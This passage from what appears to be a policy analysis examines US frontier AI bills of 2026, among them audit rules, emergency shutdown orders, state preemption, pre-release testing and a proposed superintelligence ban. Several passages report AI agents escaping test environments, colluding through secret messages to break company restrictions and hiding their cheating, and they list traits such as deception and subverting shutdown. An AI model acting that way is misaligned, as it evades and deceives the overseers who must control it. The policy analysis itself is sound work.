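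For the yearly compliance audit, the bill forbids financial interests between developer and auditor, as well as payments that depend on the result. It does not repeat these rules for verification organizations, although their judgments matter more. For the rules to cover those organizations, the under secretary would have to include them in the licensing rules.

The bill gives auditors a fairly good incentive not to be lenient. An organization must lose its license if models it has verified turn out to have inadequate safeguards, unless it had identified the problem and recommended an adequate fix that the developer did not make, so an auditor in doubt would do better to report a problem than to ignore it. The under secretary could also order an extra assessment at any time to check an earlier finding, and the Government Accountability Office would report every year on whether the organizations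 were independent.

The auditors' immunity from lawsuits weakens this incentive. After a catastrophe, victims could sue a licensed auditor only for death or serious physical injury, and only if they proved by clear and convincing evidence that its willful misconduct caused the harm. An auditor needs some protection, because the damages from one catastrophe could be many times its assets. But the bill would protect even a reckless auditor, which is hard to justify.

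### How safe is safe enough

Auditors would judge whether a developer has achieved "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation", which means that a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. The comparison has to take account of both probability and magnitude. On the most natural reading, a model passes if

B > p × H

where B is the value of its expected benefits, p the probability of a catastrophe and H the harm that the catastrophe would cause. Suppose that a model is worth $50 billion to the public and that the catastrophe would do $1 trillion of damage. The model would be acceptable with any probability of catastrophe below 5 percent.

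Weighing benefits against risks is sensible in principle and close to what Gary Marcus asked for in 2023. But the bill sets no upper limit on risk, so a very dangerous model could pass if it were useful enough. The bill also does not require the benefits to go to the people who bear the risk. Nobody can reliably estimate the probability of an event that has never happened, so two honest auditors could reach opposite conclusions about the same model. The under secretary can set minimum requirements for assessments, and would probably need to do so to make the results comparable.

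### After a bad assessment

If an organization finds a developer's safeguards inadequate, it recommends corrective actions. The developer then has 14 days to describe what it has done or intends to do. The organization has seven more days to give a signed opinion on whether that is enough. The developer must send the opinion to the under secretary within 30 days of receiving the original report. If new information undermines an earlier finding, the organization must report this within seven days instead of waiting for the next regular assessment.

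The developer must respond to the recommendations, but the bill does not clearly require it to follow them. It can be fined up to $1 million a day for failing to hire an organization, denying the organization access or not filing the required reports, but not for having inadequate safeguards. A developer could reply that it intended to do nothing, then publish the redacted report and keep selling the model.

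Bad publicity would deter some companies from doing this, and the report would be damaging evidence in a later lawsuit. The under secretary might also find some authority in the bill's instruction to write rules on "circumstances mandating corrective action". But the phrase is in a list of rules for auditors, and a developer would argue that it applies only to them.

The government gains real power over the model only if the danger is imminent. An organization that finds an imminent catastrophic risk must refer it to the commerce secretary within 72 hours. The June draft would have allowed seven days to refer it to the attorney general, who would have had to go to court.

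### Emergency orders

The commerce secretary could suspend or restrict a frontier developer's development, deployment or internal use of a model after finding an imminent catastrophic risk. The power would cover frontier developers of every size and take effect as soon as the bill became law. The secretary could stop a company from training a model further or from using one it had never released. A developer might object that a model still below 10^26 operations is not yet a frontier model, and a committee should settle this before an emergency arises.

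An order could shut a model down completely, exclude certain users or purposes, or allow the model to run only with specified safeguards. Unless the secretary decides otherwise, the order also covers modified versions of the model and later models trained in substantial part on its outputs, which would stop a developer from evading the order by distillation. But the order binds only the developer, its affiliates and successors, and people who knowingly act in concert with them. Someone unconnected to them who had already downloaded an open-weight model could go on using it.

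The secretary first issues a provisional order, based on a preliminary determination. The developer gets notice and a chance to fix the problem beforehand, unless there is no time because of the danger. The order lasts up to 45 days. The developer can request a hearing within the first ten days, and the secretary must hold it and reach a decision within 30 days of the request. The secretary can issue a final order after making a full written finding while the provisional order is in force. The final order lasts 90 days, and the secretary can renew it any number of times, with a new finding each time. The secretary must rescind the order once the danger has passed.

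At the hearing the government has the burden of proof, but it has to show only that "adequate evidence" supports the order. The secretary, or a hearing officer the secretary chooses, decides whether it does. A developer can challenge a final order in the federal district court in Washington, D.C., but has to show that it is arbitrary, an abuse of discretion or otherwise unlawful. Except for constitutional claims, no court can review a provisional order until a final one follows. The government could therefore keep a company's main product off the market for 45 days and then let the order lapse, without defending it to a judge on the facts. This burden on the company is reasonable if the danger is real, but heavy if the secretary is mistaken or is punishing it for some other reason.

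The word "imminent" might limit the secretary less than it seems to. The bill defines an imminent catastrophic risk as "a present or impending catastrophic risk". A model that today presents a foreseeable and material risk of a disaster in five years arguably qualifies, because the risk is already present. The section's title suggests that the sponsors meant something more urgent. A court would have to choose between the definition and the ordinary meaning of "imminent".

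Violating an order carries a civil penalty of up to $10 million, and each day counts as a separate violation. A company that ignored an order for a month would owe up to $300 million, which the largest developers could afford. They would probably worry more about the criminal penalty for willful violations, which is up to ten years in prison, as under S. 5616.

The section would also be the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a frontier model on the grounds of imminent catastrophic risk. No other statute could authorize such a restriction unless it expressly referred to this section, so the Lieu–Moran bill's shutdown power would need an amendment to work alongside it. Developers would gain some protection from improvised orders, and Congress would receive a copy of every emergency order within three days.

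### The dispute over state laws

The June draft would have barred states for three years from enforcing any law "specifically regulating the development" of an AI model. It would not have affected laws on the use of models after deployment, laws of general applicability, or common-law claims such as product liability. The Tech Times headline *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) was misleading because most consumer protection law falls into these exempt groups. But the draft would have displaced the frontier safety laws of California and New York, and a similar measure that Illinois lawmakers had just passed.

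In its list of questions and answers, Trahan's office used the softer term "federalize" for what the draft would do to these three laws. It reserved the word "preempt" for two California laws, on training data and watermarks. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) pointed out that the draft does not make this distinction.

According to McGuireWoods' *The Great American AI Act* (2026), the House Democrats' commission considered the draft inadequate to the scale of the issue. Labor unions and consumer advocates also opposed it, according to Tech Times. Groups that worry about the same catastrophic risks as the sponsors opposed it too. Brad Carson of Americans for Responsible Innovation called preemption a "generational mistake", and his group ran advertisements against it in Trahan's home state. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI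 liked the draft's attention to loss of control, but told Roll Call that a national standard "should protect at least as much as it preempts". In the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*, Sacha Haworth of the Tech Oversight Project complained that the draft "replaces a state floor with a federal ceiling". Some conservatives also disliked the draft. Chip Roy, a Texas Republican, told the Examiner that preemption was a "non-starter".

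The draft's schedule supports Steinhauser's point. The states would have lost their powers on the day of enactment, but developers would have had a year to publish their frameworks and hire auditors. The federal rules and the preemption would both have expired after three years, so the states would have given up three years of their own rules in exchange for about two years of the main federal ones.

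Obernolte and Trahan defended a single standard in a joint article quoted by DLA Piper. They argued that companies build the most advanced systems in one state and people use them in all 50, so protections "that depend on your zip code are not enough". Trahan's office added that state attorneys general could enforce the federal rules, which would keep the federal government from being "a single point of failure". Supporters also argue that consistent rules are better for innovation, according to the American Action Forum's *Breaking Down the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act*.

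The complaint about a patchwork of state laws is not very persuasive for frontier models today. DLA Piper found that the draft borrowed heavily from the three state laws, which are similar, so a company that complies with one already does most of what the others require. The better argument is that 50 legislatures could eventually require 50 different audits. In response, Carson can point out that states have passed laws while Congress has stalled.

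The clause in H.R. 9925 is narrower, blocking state requirements on AI developers in only three areas, all concerning catastrophic risk: disclosure, outside audits and incident reports. It exempts laws that protect minors, and California's law on training data would probably survive. The *Section-by-Section Summary* from Congresswoman Lori Trahan's office confirms that the clause targets the California, New York and Illinois frontier laws.

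In other respects the new clause is worse for the states. It never expires, so the states could regain their powers only if Congress passed another law. It again takes effect a year before the first federal frameworks are due. It also protects all AI developers, including those too small for the federal framework and audit requirements.

The wording is likely to cause lawsuits. The clause covers only laws that impose "new substantive obligations", and California could argue that obligations older than the federal act are not new. If a court reads the clause literally, a state could not make a developer publish a safety plan but might be able to forbid the developer to train a model at all, since a ban involves no disclosure, audit or report. A court could still strike down such a ban for conflicting with the federal scheme.

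### Trahan's revisions and the SAFE AI Act

On 19 November 2026, after Democrats had won control of both chambers, Trahan proposed revisions to the bill. The revisions are hers, not Obernolte's, and do not change the text of H.R. 9925. They would treat state law as a minimum, so developers would still have to meet state requirements. Here she concedes the main point Carson and Haworth had made against the June draft.

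Trahan's revisions also include corrective orders, which could be used after a bad assessment but before an emergency. At present, a developer can ignore an auditor's recommendations until the danger is imminent, when it may be too late to fix anything. She also wants a new office in the Commerce Department. The bill as introduced creates an under secretary but no office to support that official.

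These changes would make the bill safer and probably easier to get through a Democratic committee, but would lose it support elsewhere. The Washington Examiner reported that Trump administration officials and many in the industry wanted preemption. If the bill left state rules in place, companies would have less reason to accept its audits, and Trump would have less reason to sign it. The bill would also need Republican votes in the Senate.

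Democrats Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs and Republican Celeste Maloy have a separate outline for a SAFE AI Act. Like the Blumenthal–Hawley framework of 2023, it is not a bill that Congress can vote on. The most important details in H.R. 9925, such as who pays the auditor and which state laws remain in force, depend on exact wording, which an outline does not provide.

### Status and the new House caucus

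The House referred H.R. 9925 to the Energy and Commerce Committee and the Science Committee the day it was introduced. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists no later action and no sponsors beyond the original six. Obernolte and Trahan both belong to Energy and Commerce, but neither has a leadership role there, as IAPP's *A view from DC* noted in June. Suhas Subramanyam, a Virginia Democrat and one of the six, had defended the bill, calling it "not perfect" but able to pass in this Congress. It will lapse on 3 January 2027 unless Congress acts in the few weeks left.

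Beyer, Nathaniel Moran of Texas and George Whitesides, a California Democrat, are launching a House AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, according to Newsweek's *AI Regulations Take Center Stage in Congress With New Bipartisan Caucus* (2026). It would be the first congressional caucus specifically about the safety and security risks of advanced AI. Whitesides said that the debate in Washington too often presents a "false choice" between doing nothing and banning AI. A caucus is an informal group and cannot hold a markup, but it could help members who want a successor bill agree on a text. They already have several to choose from, including Beyer's outline and Moran's kill switch bill.

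## The Warner bill and the Senate leadership talks

While the FRONTIER Act was in a House committee, senators were working on two competing plans. A bill from Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat and vice chair of the Intelligence Committee, would set enforceable safety standards and give the government access to new models before release. John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar were negotiating a draft that would let the government block a release. In the last week of September 2026, Cruz stopped Warner's bill on the Senate floor, and he and Klobuchar acknowledged that their talks had stalled.

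### Warner's July bill

Warner had already introduced the Secure A.I. Development Act, S. 5061, in July. It is easy to confuse with the September bill because both would create a federal board for AI risks. According to PolicyRisk's *Secure A.I. Development Act of 2026*, developers would have to register frontier models and give the NSA each model's weights and details of how it runs at least 21 days before putting it on the market. The bill would also create an Artificial Intelligence Risk Board at the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a public registry of models, an NSA test-bed and databases of incidents.

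The text from Sen. Warner's office (2026) defines a frontier model without a compute threshold. The definition covers any model, or system combining several models, that shows or could be modified to show "high levels of performance at tasks that pose a serious risk" to national security, the economy, or public health or safety. It would cover the small virus-design model that Brad Smith described to senators in 2023, which a compute threshold misses. It could also cover a group of agents that are dangerous only in combination.

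The drawback is that a developer would have to find out what its model can do before knowing whether the law applied. The words "could be modified" make this harder, because nobody can test every way of training a model further. Adding a compute threshold would be useful because the largest developers would at least know in advance that they are covered.

The fine for failing to comply would be at least $100,000 for each day the model remained available, a tenth of the minimum in Hawley and Blumenthal's S. 2938. If a new model brought in $10 billion a year, or about $27 million a day, releasing it 21 days early would be worth about $575 million, while a full year of minimum fines would cost $36.5 million. The bill allows larger fines, but the minimum would not deter a large company.

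In its July announcement, Sen. Warner's office (2026) described testing before deployment as mandatory but incident reporting as voluntary. Warner also announced a bill against AI-generated sexual images of children and of adults who have not consented. It would set up a separate federal testing process for those harms and let victims sue. Its short title is the SAFE AI Act, but it is unrelated to the House outline of the same name by Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy.

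### The September bill

Warner's second bill, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act of 2026, would require developers to report some incidents within 30 days and others, presumably the most serious, within 72 hours. Developers would also have to give the government access to a new model at least 45 days before release, more than twice the notice in the July bill. The bill would also create an AI Safety Board in the Commerce Department.

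Brian Schatz, a Hawaii Democrat, joined Warner as a sponsor. In a 24 September release carried by Targeted News Service, Schatz's office said the two had introduced "sweeping legislation to establish enforceable safety and security standards" for the most advanced AI. The bill apparently still had no number when Warner took it to the floor five days later.

The release limits the standards to the most advanced AI, but *Schatz Pushes AI Oversight As Tech Goes Rogue* (Grube, 2026) describes a duty to share "any new models" with the government. The difference matters to small companies and universities. The narrower reading is more plausible, because a duty covering every new model would overwhelm the board with harmless ones.

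It is not clear whether the board could delay or refuse a release. If the 45 days only give officials time with the model, a developer could release it on day 46 whatever the testers found. That would still be an improvement on S. 2938, which guarantees testers no fixed period before release. If releasing a model that fails the board's standards were illegal, the board would have something close to a veto. The word "enforceable" could mean such a ban or a fine after release. For an open-weight model, a fine after release would not recover the copies.

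Waiting 45 days would cost the company in the example above about $1.2 billion in sales if its model were otherwise ready. The actual loss would be smaller, because developers already spend time on their own tests and the government could run its tests alongside them. Updates could be a bigger problem, because if every update counted as a new model, a fix for a dangerous flaw would also have to wait 45 days. A sensible version of the rule would let developers release such fixes at once and submit them for testing afterward.

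A deadline that counts back from public release also comes too late for some of the dangers that prompted the bill, because in 2026 some models broke out of test environments before the public had access to them. The coalition letter that Americans for Responsible Innovation signed on 16 September said that companies "have not been fully transparent about loss-of-control incidents with unreleased models" and asked for more examination of models before both internal and external deployment. Through the incident reports in Warner's bill, the government could learn of an escape within days, but only after it had happened.

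### The request for unanimous consent

Warner first planned to ask the Senate to pass the bill on 24 September. That day he argued that AI safety could not wait, and connected the issue to the spread of data centers in Virginia neighborhoods, according to Belmore (2026), in *Warner says AI safety can't wait*. He instead made the request on 29 September, with Schatz and Andy Kim, a New Jersey Democrat, the same day that six companies signed the White House accord.

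Belmore (2026) reported in *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection* that Cruz objected, according to Warner's office. One objection was enough to end the attempt, but the Senate did not vote the bill down, and Warner can make the same request again.

Cruz had reasons to object whatever he thought of the details. He chairs the committee with authority over the Commerce Department, and the request would have bypassed that committee before it had held a markup. He was also negotiating a rival bill. His objection is therefore weak evidence of how many Republicans would vote against mandatory testing.

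Warner probably didn't expect to pass a bill of this size five days after announcing it, but the request forced a Republican to block it in public five weeks before the midterm elections. Senators often use the procedure this way. Two of Warner's less contentious bills, on cybersecurity in health care and customer service at the Internal Revenue Service, passed the Senate and went to the House.

Schatz defended the bill in an interview with Grube just after the attempt. He called AI perhaps the most transformative technology in human history and argued that Congress should set rules before something "horrifying" happens. He said that AI agents were already escaping and doing real harm, and that the companies should therefore not be left to regulate themselves. This is a good argument for some binding rule, but it does not show that a board at Commerce, which has struggled to staff its existing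 testing center, could do the job.

Warner said on 1 October that he would keep pushing the bill, but he expected Congress to be away until after the election on 3 November.

### The Thune–Cruz–Klobuchar draft

Thune and Klobuchar's earlier AI bill, which lapsed at the end of 2024, would have regulated how companies use AI. A company using AI for certain sensitive purposes, such as running critical infrastructure, would have had to assess the risks and certify that it met federal standards. The new draft would give the government power over the most capable models themselves.

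The senators had published no text by mid-September, so most of what outsiders know comes from anonymous Reuters sources. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, describes them as two Senate aides, a lobbyist involved in the discussions and another person who knew about them. Cruz and Klobuchar have confirmed much less.

| Reported feature | Who described it |
|---|---|
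| Developers have a duty of care to design products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks | Two unnamed Senate aides |
| The government can block the release of certain models it judges unsafe | Unnamed sources |
| A developer can challenge the decision in federal court | Unnamed sources |
| Federal law overrides state AI laws | Unnamed sources |
| The talks concern catastrophic risks involving biological or nuclear threats | Cruz, in a post on X |
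| Developers must work with government experts to verify and test models | Klobuchar, as her condition for any agreement |

The bill would cover only models with the most advanced capabilities. According to Stan, Reuters named Google, Anthropic and OpenAI as the American companies with such models. A definition that covered only these three would omit Meta and xAI, which signed the White House accord as developers of frontier models. Capability rankings can change within months, so the definition would need rules for adding and removing companies.

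Cruz's description of the risks is much narrower than Warner's bill. The break-ins of summer 2026 were cyberattacks by agents that had escaped human control, and did not involve biological or nuclear weapons. Cruz may have been giving examples rather than describing the draft's full scope. If he meant his words literally, a model that was very good at hacking could be released without any federal check.

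### A duty of care and a power to block

A duty of care is flexible because Congress does not have to list every precaution in advance, and what counts as reasonable can change as researchers learn more. But courts usually decide whether a company met the duty after someone has been hurt. The result also depends on who can sue, since a duty that only the attorney general can enforce has little effect if the attorney general does not want to enforce it.

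Liability also works badly when the harm could exceed everything the company owns. If *p* is the probability of a catastrophe, *H* the harm and *A* the developer's assets, then the developer's expected liability is

p × min(H, A)

If a developer with $100 billion in assets has a 1 percent chance of causing $1 trillion in harm, the expected harm is $10 billion, but the developer's expected liability is only $1 billion. The developer would have no financial reason to pay $2 billion for a safeguard that removed the risk, even though the safeguard would be worth five times its cost.

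The best argument for combining a duty of care with a power to block a model is that the blocking power does not depend on the company's ability to pay. It is unclear whether a developer would have to wait for the government's decision before releasing a model. If developers did have to wait, the power would amount to licensing.

The right to go to federal court would protect a developer from an official who was mistaken or was punishing it for political reasons, but how much would depend on the standard judges applied. If judges had to uphold any decision that was not arbitrary, the government would win most cases. If they decided the question afresh, a judge with no technical training might have to weigh classified evidence about whether a model could help someone build a weapon.

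Timing matters as much as the standard of review. A developer would probably ask the court to suspend the government's decision while the case continued. If the court agreed, it could later reverse that order for a model on the company's own servers, but no later ruling could recall an open-weight model once it was released. Congress could address this by requiring very fast decisions and barring the release of open-weight models until the case is over.

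### Who runs the tests

Stan reported that the negotiators mainly disagreed about who would run the safety tests, and that they had not settled how much power the government would hold. Klobuchar wants government experts to verify and test the models with the developers. That would let officials check a company's results without building every test from scratch.

Letting developers test their own models instead has a practical advantage, since they know the models best and already have the computers to run them. But a developer that expects a bad result would block its product has a strong incentive to choose easy tests, or to stop looking once a model seems safe. The power to block a release would be fairly weak if it rested entirely on the developer's own evidence. Officials would at least need the right to repeat the tests and run others.

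The choice of agency also affects which senators keep oversight. The Commerce Committee oversees the Commerce Department's testing center, while the NSA answers mainly to the Intelligence and Armed Services committees. Warner's July bill would divide oversight by giving the NSA the models and putting the risk board at Commerce. That may be reasonable, since the NSA is better at testing models' hacking abilities and Commerce is better placed to publish standards, but it would give more committee chairs a say in any bill.

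### The bargain over state laws

The plan to override state laws was always likely to be difficult. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a moratorium on state AI regulation from a budget bill, and even Cruz, the moratorium's leading supporter, voted to remove it. The moratorium included no federal safety rules, but the new draft would include some, so senators who voted against the moratorium could support the draft without contradicting that vote.

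Even so, the coalition told Thune and Democratic leader Chuck Schumer on 16 September not to "eliminate strong state laws in exchange for weaker federal standards". The signatories included AI safety groups, Consumer Reports, Common Sense Media and the Institute for Family Studies, a conservative research group, so senators would find it hard to dismiss them all as one faction.

Such groups would accept preemption only if the federal rules were clearly stronger than the state laws they replaced. A power to block unsafe models would be stronger, since California's and New York's frontier laws do not require a permit before release. A duty of care limited to biological and nuclear threats might not be. The effect of preemption would also depend on whether the draft displaced only state laws on frontier safety or also those on chatbots, deepfakes and hiring.

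### From momentum to standstill

Cruz had scheduled a markup before the August recess but canceled it, saying he wanted to focus on child safety legislation. The talks looked promising again by early September, and on 10 September *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) reported that senators might introduce a bill as early as the following week. A day later, *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks* (Gold, 2026) reported that the senators disagreed over how far the bill should go, although it was still the most likely one to advance in 2026.

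*Congress' AI safety window is closing* (Everett and Gold, 2026) reported that by 16 September the window for action before the midterms was "essentially shut". Cruz and Klobuchar confirmed the standstill on the record at the end of the month. In *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026), Cruz said "we don't yet have bipartisan agreement on that bill" and that any markup would have to wait for the lame duck, the session between the election and the start of the new Congress, which he said frustrated him. The article appeared on the morning of the day he blocked Warner's bill.

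The talks are not known to have led to an introduced bill or a markup. The election also changed what each side could gain from a deal. The lame-duck session is Republicans' last chance to settle the terms while they control the Senate. Democrats can wait until January and write the first draft themselves, while the state laws they want to keep remain in force.

Waiting also has disadvantages for Democrats. They will still need Republican votes to reach 60 in the Senate, and Trump can veto anything they pass. Thune's participation is valuable because other Republicans are more likely to accept limits on AI companies that their own leader has negotiated. But if the talks produced a weak bill, Democrats would have given up a better negotiating position for it.

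### Cantwell's framework

Maria Cantwell of Washington, the senior Democrat on the Commerce Committee, published her own framework in October. Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms* called it a comprehensive plan to address "catastrophic" risks from AI. The same day, a House Democrat released a draft bill to make it easier for people harmed by AI systems to sue the developers. The two proposals could complement each other, because victims cannot easily sue after the worst catastrophes, and a regulator concerned only with catastrophes would ignore most ordinary harms.

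Cantwell is in line to replace Cruz as chair in January and could then put her own text before the committee instead of waiting for Cruz to schedule another senator's. In 2024 she sponsored a bill to give the AI Safety Institute, now the Commerce Department's testing center, a permanent basis in law. The committee approved it, but it lapsed. It relied on voluntary standards, so a plan with binding rules on catastrophic risk would go considerably further.

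Cantwell has also kept working with Republicans. On 17 November, she and Mike Rounds of South Dakota wrote to Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, asking for a national effort to defend against AI-enabled cyberattacks. The senators warned that AI finds weaknesses in software "faster than many organizations can respond" (Greig and Smalley, 2026, *Lawmakers call on White House to develop defensive AI cyber systems*). They added that even when a fix exists, testing and installing it across connected systems can take weeks or months.

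The senators also cited reports from banks that more and more AI agents are accessing bank accounts, and that several banks cannot tell whether an agent is rogue or working for a customer. Rules on frontier developers would not solve this, because the agent might run on an older or foreign model. In the letter, the senators ask the administration to strengthen defenses and do not propose restricting any model's release, which probably made it easier for a Republican to sign.

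### A new committee

One proposal for the new Democratic majority is to create a committee on AI, either a select committee in one chamber or a joint committee of both. Several committees now handle AI bills, including Commerce, Judiciary and Energy in the Senate. A single committee could build up an expert staff and follow the whole subject.

The usefulness of a select committee on AI would depend on whether it could mark up bills. The House Select Committee on the Climate Crisis, which Democrats created in 2019, could hold hearings and recommend laws but could not send a bill to the floor. An AI committee with the same limits could question executives and publish the evidence, but a testing mandate would still have to pass through Commerce or another standing committee.

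The Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, which Congress created in 1946, was far more powerful. Its members came from both chambers and could send legislation to the House and the Senate, and the Atomic Energy Commission had to keep them "fully and currently informed". It gave Congress expertise on a secret and technical subject. Critics accused it of being too close to the nuclear industry, and Congress abolished it in 1977. An AI committee could become too close to AI companies if its members came mostly from places that depend on them. The chairs of existing committees would also have to give up some of their authority, which they seldom agree to do.

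### The defense bill

The annual defense authorization appeals to sponsors of AI provisions because Congress has passed one every year for more than six decades. A senator who dislikes an AI provision may still vote for the whole bill to avoid opposing military pay. But negotiators normally ask the leaders of the relevant committee to approve any provision outside defense. To get his Commerce Department board into the bill before January, Warner would therefore probably need the consent of Cruz, who had just objected to it.

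Supporters of preemption tried to use the defense bill in late 2025, when House Republican leaders looked for a way to add limits on state AI laws to it. Negotiators released a final text without the limits, and Trump issued his order against those laws days later. The bill did require the Pentagon to set up a steering committee on the future of AI, a much easier subject because it concerned the military's own planning. The defense bill for fiscal year 2027 is not known to require private developers to submit frontier models for testing.

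As vice chair of the Intelligence Committee, Warner helps write the yearly bill that authorizes the intelligence agencies. That bill often passes as part of the defense bill, which gives him an unusual advantage if he wants to pass AI provisions that way. The NSA test-bed in his July bill would fit naturally. A duty on companies to hand over their models would be harder to include, because it would regulate private business.

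## The bill to ban superintelligence

In September 2026 Bernie Sanders, whose data center bill would slow AI only indirectly, proposed the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act to limit the models themselves. It would permanently forbid anyone to develop or deploy AI that outperforms people at most mental work, and pause the development of other advanced models until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had written rules for them. Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, is the House sponsor. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) described Sanders as the first prominent American politician to call for an outright ban on superintelligence.

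The sponsors announced the bill on 3 September and released its text on 23 September. MeriTalk reported that Sanders had introduced it on 3 September, but his Senate office called it "forthcoming legislation" in that day's announcement, *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*. The sponsors appear to have changed their definition of superintelligence between the announcement and the release of the text.

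### Defining superintelligence

*The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar's summary from the time of the announcement, covers any system that can "match or exceed" human cognitive performance across a broad range of domains or tasks, or that could easily be modified to do so. *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026) reports that the text released on 23 September is narrower and covers only systems that exceed human performance in most domains or tasks.

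With the word "match", the bill would also have banned artificial general intelligence (AGI), which Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) described as AI that could equal human reasoning. OpenAI released its Astra model on the day of the announcement, and Axios reported that the company's president, Greg Brockman, said it could be powerful enough to qualify as AGI. If Brockman was right, the first definition would have banned Astra.

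Even if the bill dropped the word "match", it would still need to specify which humans to compare the system with. Suppose a model beats the average adult on 80 of 100 mental tasks, a trained professional on 45 and the world's best specialist on 10. The model is a superintelligence by the first comparison but not by the other two. Today's leading models would probably count as superintelligences if compared with the average adult, who cannot write software, translate Portuguese or read an X-ray. The bill would also need to specify whether speed counts, because a model that does a job no better than a person but finishes it in a hundredth of the time has arguably exceeded human performance.

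The philosopher Nick Bostrom's well-known 2014 definition avoids some of this problem by requiring an intellect that "greatly exceeds" human cognitive performance in "virtually all" domains of interest. The sponsors' definition has neither qualification. Adding both would exempt current models more clearly, but it would also let developers get much closer to building a dangerous system before the ban applied.

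A system also qualifies if it could plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity. This criterion is closer to what worries the sponsors, but nobody can test for it directly. Testers would have to measure related skills, such as the system's ability to hack or copy itself onto other computers, and guess whether they would be enough. That also depends on factors outside the model, including how many copies are running and how good everyone else's defenses are. The 3 September summary included "undermining the U.S. government" in this category, a phrase that a court could stretch to cover a system that is good at political propaganda.

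S. 2938, Hawley and Blumenthal's evaluation bill, defines superintelligence differently:

| | Sanders–Casar summary, 3 September | Sanders–Casar text, 23 September | S. 2938 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ability compared with humans | Matches or exceeds | Exceeds | Matches or exceeds |
| Breadth | A broad range of domains or tasks | Most domains or tasks | Most domains |
| Must work autonomously for long stretches | No | No | Yes |
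| Must be able to modify itself in ways that could evade control | No | No | Yes |
| Another way to qualify | Ability to disempower humanity | Ability to destroy or disempower humanity | None |
| Consequence | Ban | Ban | The Energy Department draws up options for Congress |

The definition of superintelligence in S. 2938 requires all three characteristics, so it would not cover a system that excelled at everything but only answered questions and could not change its own code. The Sanders–Casar bill would ban that system for its ability alone. Supporters of a ban could reasonably argue that engineers would need only a few weeks to make such a system autonomous, since developers already turn question-answering models into agents by giving them tools and a goal.

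The vagueness is also much more serious in the Sanders–Casar bill, because someone who misjudged what counts as superintelligence could go to prison, whereas the same mistake by the Energy Department under S. 2938 would lead only to an unnecessary report. Courts can strike down criminal laws that do not give ordinary people fair notice of what is illegal, and a developer's lawyers would ask a court to strike down this one. Congress could reduce the problem by having the Energy Department publish a list of tests and passing scores before anyone could be prosecuted.

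### The precursor characteristics

Casar told Roll Call and other reporters that the bill also bans systems that display "superintelligence precursor characteristics". These include the ability to "uplift" the design of nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans, and to modify the system's own functions. Stan reports that the sponsors' section-by-section summary describes self-modification as a warning sign, which would be a far milder rule than a ban.

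As Casar reads the bill, the ban would cover a lot of existing AI. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) argued that by the sponsors' own account, AI already in use has the traits they want to ban. This objection is strong. Sanders's Senate office justified the bill partly by citing the July break-in, when more than 1,000 OpenAI agents exchanged secret messages and worked together to break the company's restrictions. Those agents also tried to hide their cheating, according to Axios. If a capacity to deceive is enough for the ban to apply, the models behind those agents would count as illegal precursors.

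Part of the difficulty is that what a model can do differs from what it tends to do. Any model that writes fluently can write a convincing lie, and a model that could not would be useless for writing fiction or training staff to recognize fraud. But people fear a model that deceives its developers for its own purposes. Similarly, a coding agent that rewrites the program it runs in has modified its own functions, and programmers routinely ask agents to do this. The weapons characteristic is easier to define because testers can compare what people achieve with and without the model, as S. 5616, a 2024 bill, would have required.

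The provisions on removing dangerous capabilities suggest a more workable reading. The new department would supervise the removal of abilities that Sanders and Casar say include "subverting shutdown commands or conducting unauthorized cyberattacks", but it would supervise the destruction only of superintelligence itself. A developer whose model showed a precursor could then repair the model instead of deleting it.

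But such repairs are difficult. Developers usually train a model to refuse dangerous requests, which leaves the underlying knowledge in place, and users can sometimes get at it with a jailbreak. Removing the knowledge tends to damage related skills. Finding security flaws in someone else's software takes the same skill as finding them in your own, so a model that could no longer hack would be worse at defense. Anyone who has the weights of an open-weight model can often train a removed ability back in. The department would have to decide how much remaining ability to tolerate, and that decision would affect developers more than the definition of superintelligence would.

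### Which models the pause covers

The pause would apply to systems trained with 10^25 or more operations and would start at once, Stan reports. The threshold is a tenth of the one in S. 2938 and the FRONTIER Act, and the same as the figure at which the European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk. A model with 300 billion parameters trained on 5.6 trillion tokens would reach it:

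6 × (3 × 10^11) × (5.6 × 10^12) ≈ 10^25

Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, from 2024, took nearly four times the threshold of 10^25 operations to train. By outside estimates, more than 30 models had passed the threshold by the middle of 2025. The pause would cover the next flagship model of every large American developer and many lesser ones. Renting leading 2023 chips at $2 an hour, a developer can reach 10^25 operations for about $14 million, which a well-funded startup can afford. The argument that a compute threshold spares small companies was fairly good for S. 5616 but is much weaker here.

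A pause on development would not by itself take existing chatbots off the market, but it might block updates to them. Developers keep training their models after release, partly to fix dangerous behavior, and a pause that covered this work would leave known flaws in products that millions of people use. The bill should exempt training whose only purpose is to make an existing model safer, though officials would then have to check that developers were not using the exemption to make their models more capable.

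Developers could also continue to improve models below the threshold. On the earlier assumption that better algorithms halve the computing needed for a given ability every year, a model trained with just under 10^25 operations after *t* years would be as capable as one that takes

10^25 × 2^t

operations now. After two years this is 4 × 10^25, and after about three years and four months it is 10^26. A short pause would hold back the frontier fairly well, while a long one would need a threshold that falls over time.

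### What would end the pause

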